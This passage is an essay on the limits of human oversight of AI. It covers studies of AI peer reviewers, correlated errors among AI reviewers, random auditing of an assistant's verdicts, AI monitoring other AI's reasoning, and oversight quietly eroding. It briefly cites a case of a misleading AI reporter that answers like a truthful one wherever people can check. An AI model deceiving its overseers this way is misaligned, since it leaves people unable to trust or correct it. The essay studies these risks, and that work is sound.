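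People who rely on an assistant have to know when to believe it. The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference on AI tried out AI reviews of submitted papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey found them useful, but 49.4 per cent thought the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Readers who know the subject can notice such gaps, but someone who needs the assistant because the subject is beyond them may not.

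Asking several assistants helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each of three reviewers misses a flaw 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always miss the same flaws. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals, and found that AI reviewers overlapped with one another in 20.9 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers. Most points that only the AIs raised were correct, so the AIs were still a useful addition to a human panel.

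If the weak claim is true, humans could still control an assistant by auditing it. They would pick some of its verdicts at random, study the corresponding solutions until they understood them, and check whether the assistant had been right. If 2 per cent of its verdicts were wrong, auditing 150 would reveal at least one mistake about 95 per cent of the time. That holds for ten thousand verdicts or ten million, so humans wouldn't have to audit more as the volume of work grew.

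However, each audit might take longer as the solutions became more complex, and audits, like tests of outcomes, tend to miss rare mistakes. If the strong claim were true of a solution, people couldn't audit the verdict on it at all. They could test the assistant on easier cases, but in the story of the diamond and the vault, a truthful reporter and a misleading one gave the same answers wherever people could check them.

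People who rely on an assistant still have to trust it, but judging one assistant is a much smaller job than judging a million designs if they can understand a fair sample of those designs.

Overseers already depend on AI. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems increasingly monitor the reasoning of other AI systems. Its interviews with experts at AI developers and elsewhere suggest that current models often still reason in text people can read, but that this may not last.

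### What optimists and pessimists rely on

Optimists can cite AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which concludes that existing techniques largely work well for current systems. They can add that benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI's real work is growing, that models still need people for judgement, and that assistants will make reviewers faster. All these points concern d and r, so they support relying on direct human judgement only if the weak claim is true. Someone who believes the strong claim can still be an optimist, but only by trusting indirect checks, which would have to catch harms like that of the river microbe.

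A common pessimistic argument also needs only the weak claim. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, discusses METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. She worries that if each model helps build the next one sooner, people will have less time each round to verify that the new model is safe. The argument doesn't require any concept that humans can't learn. People could run out of time to understand an explanation even if Deutsch is right that they can understand any explanation.

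Other pessimists rely on the strong claim when they compare humans to chimpanzees. The people Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the extent and impact of "non-human concepts" in AI systems.

The two kinds of pessimist should want different things from a slowdown. If the problem is that reviewers can't keep up with the AI, an extra year lets people train more reviewers, build better tools and work through more of the backlog. If humans cannot understand some solutions, the extra year won't change that, though it does allow longer trials of the solutions' effects. Slowing an AI down by Aaronson's factor k has the same limitation.

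Human oversight could also fall behind without anyone noticing. AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends. The software company that He and colleagues studied measured its success by the number of changes that went into its product. That number kept rising while the share of those changes with a written human comment fell by nearly half.
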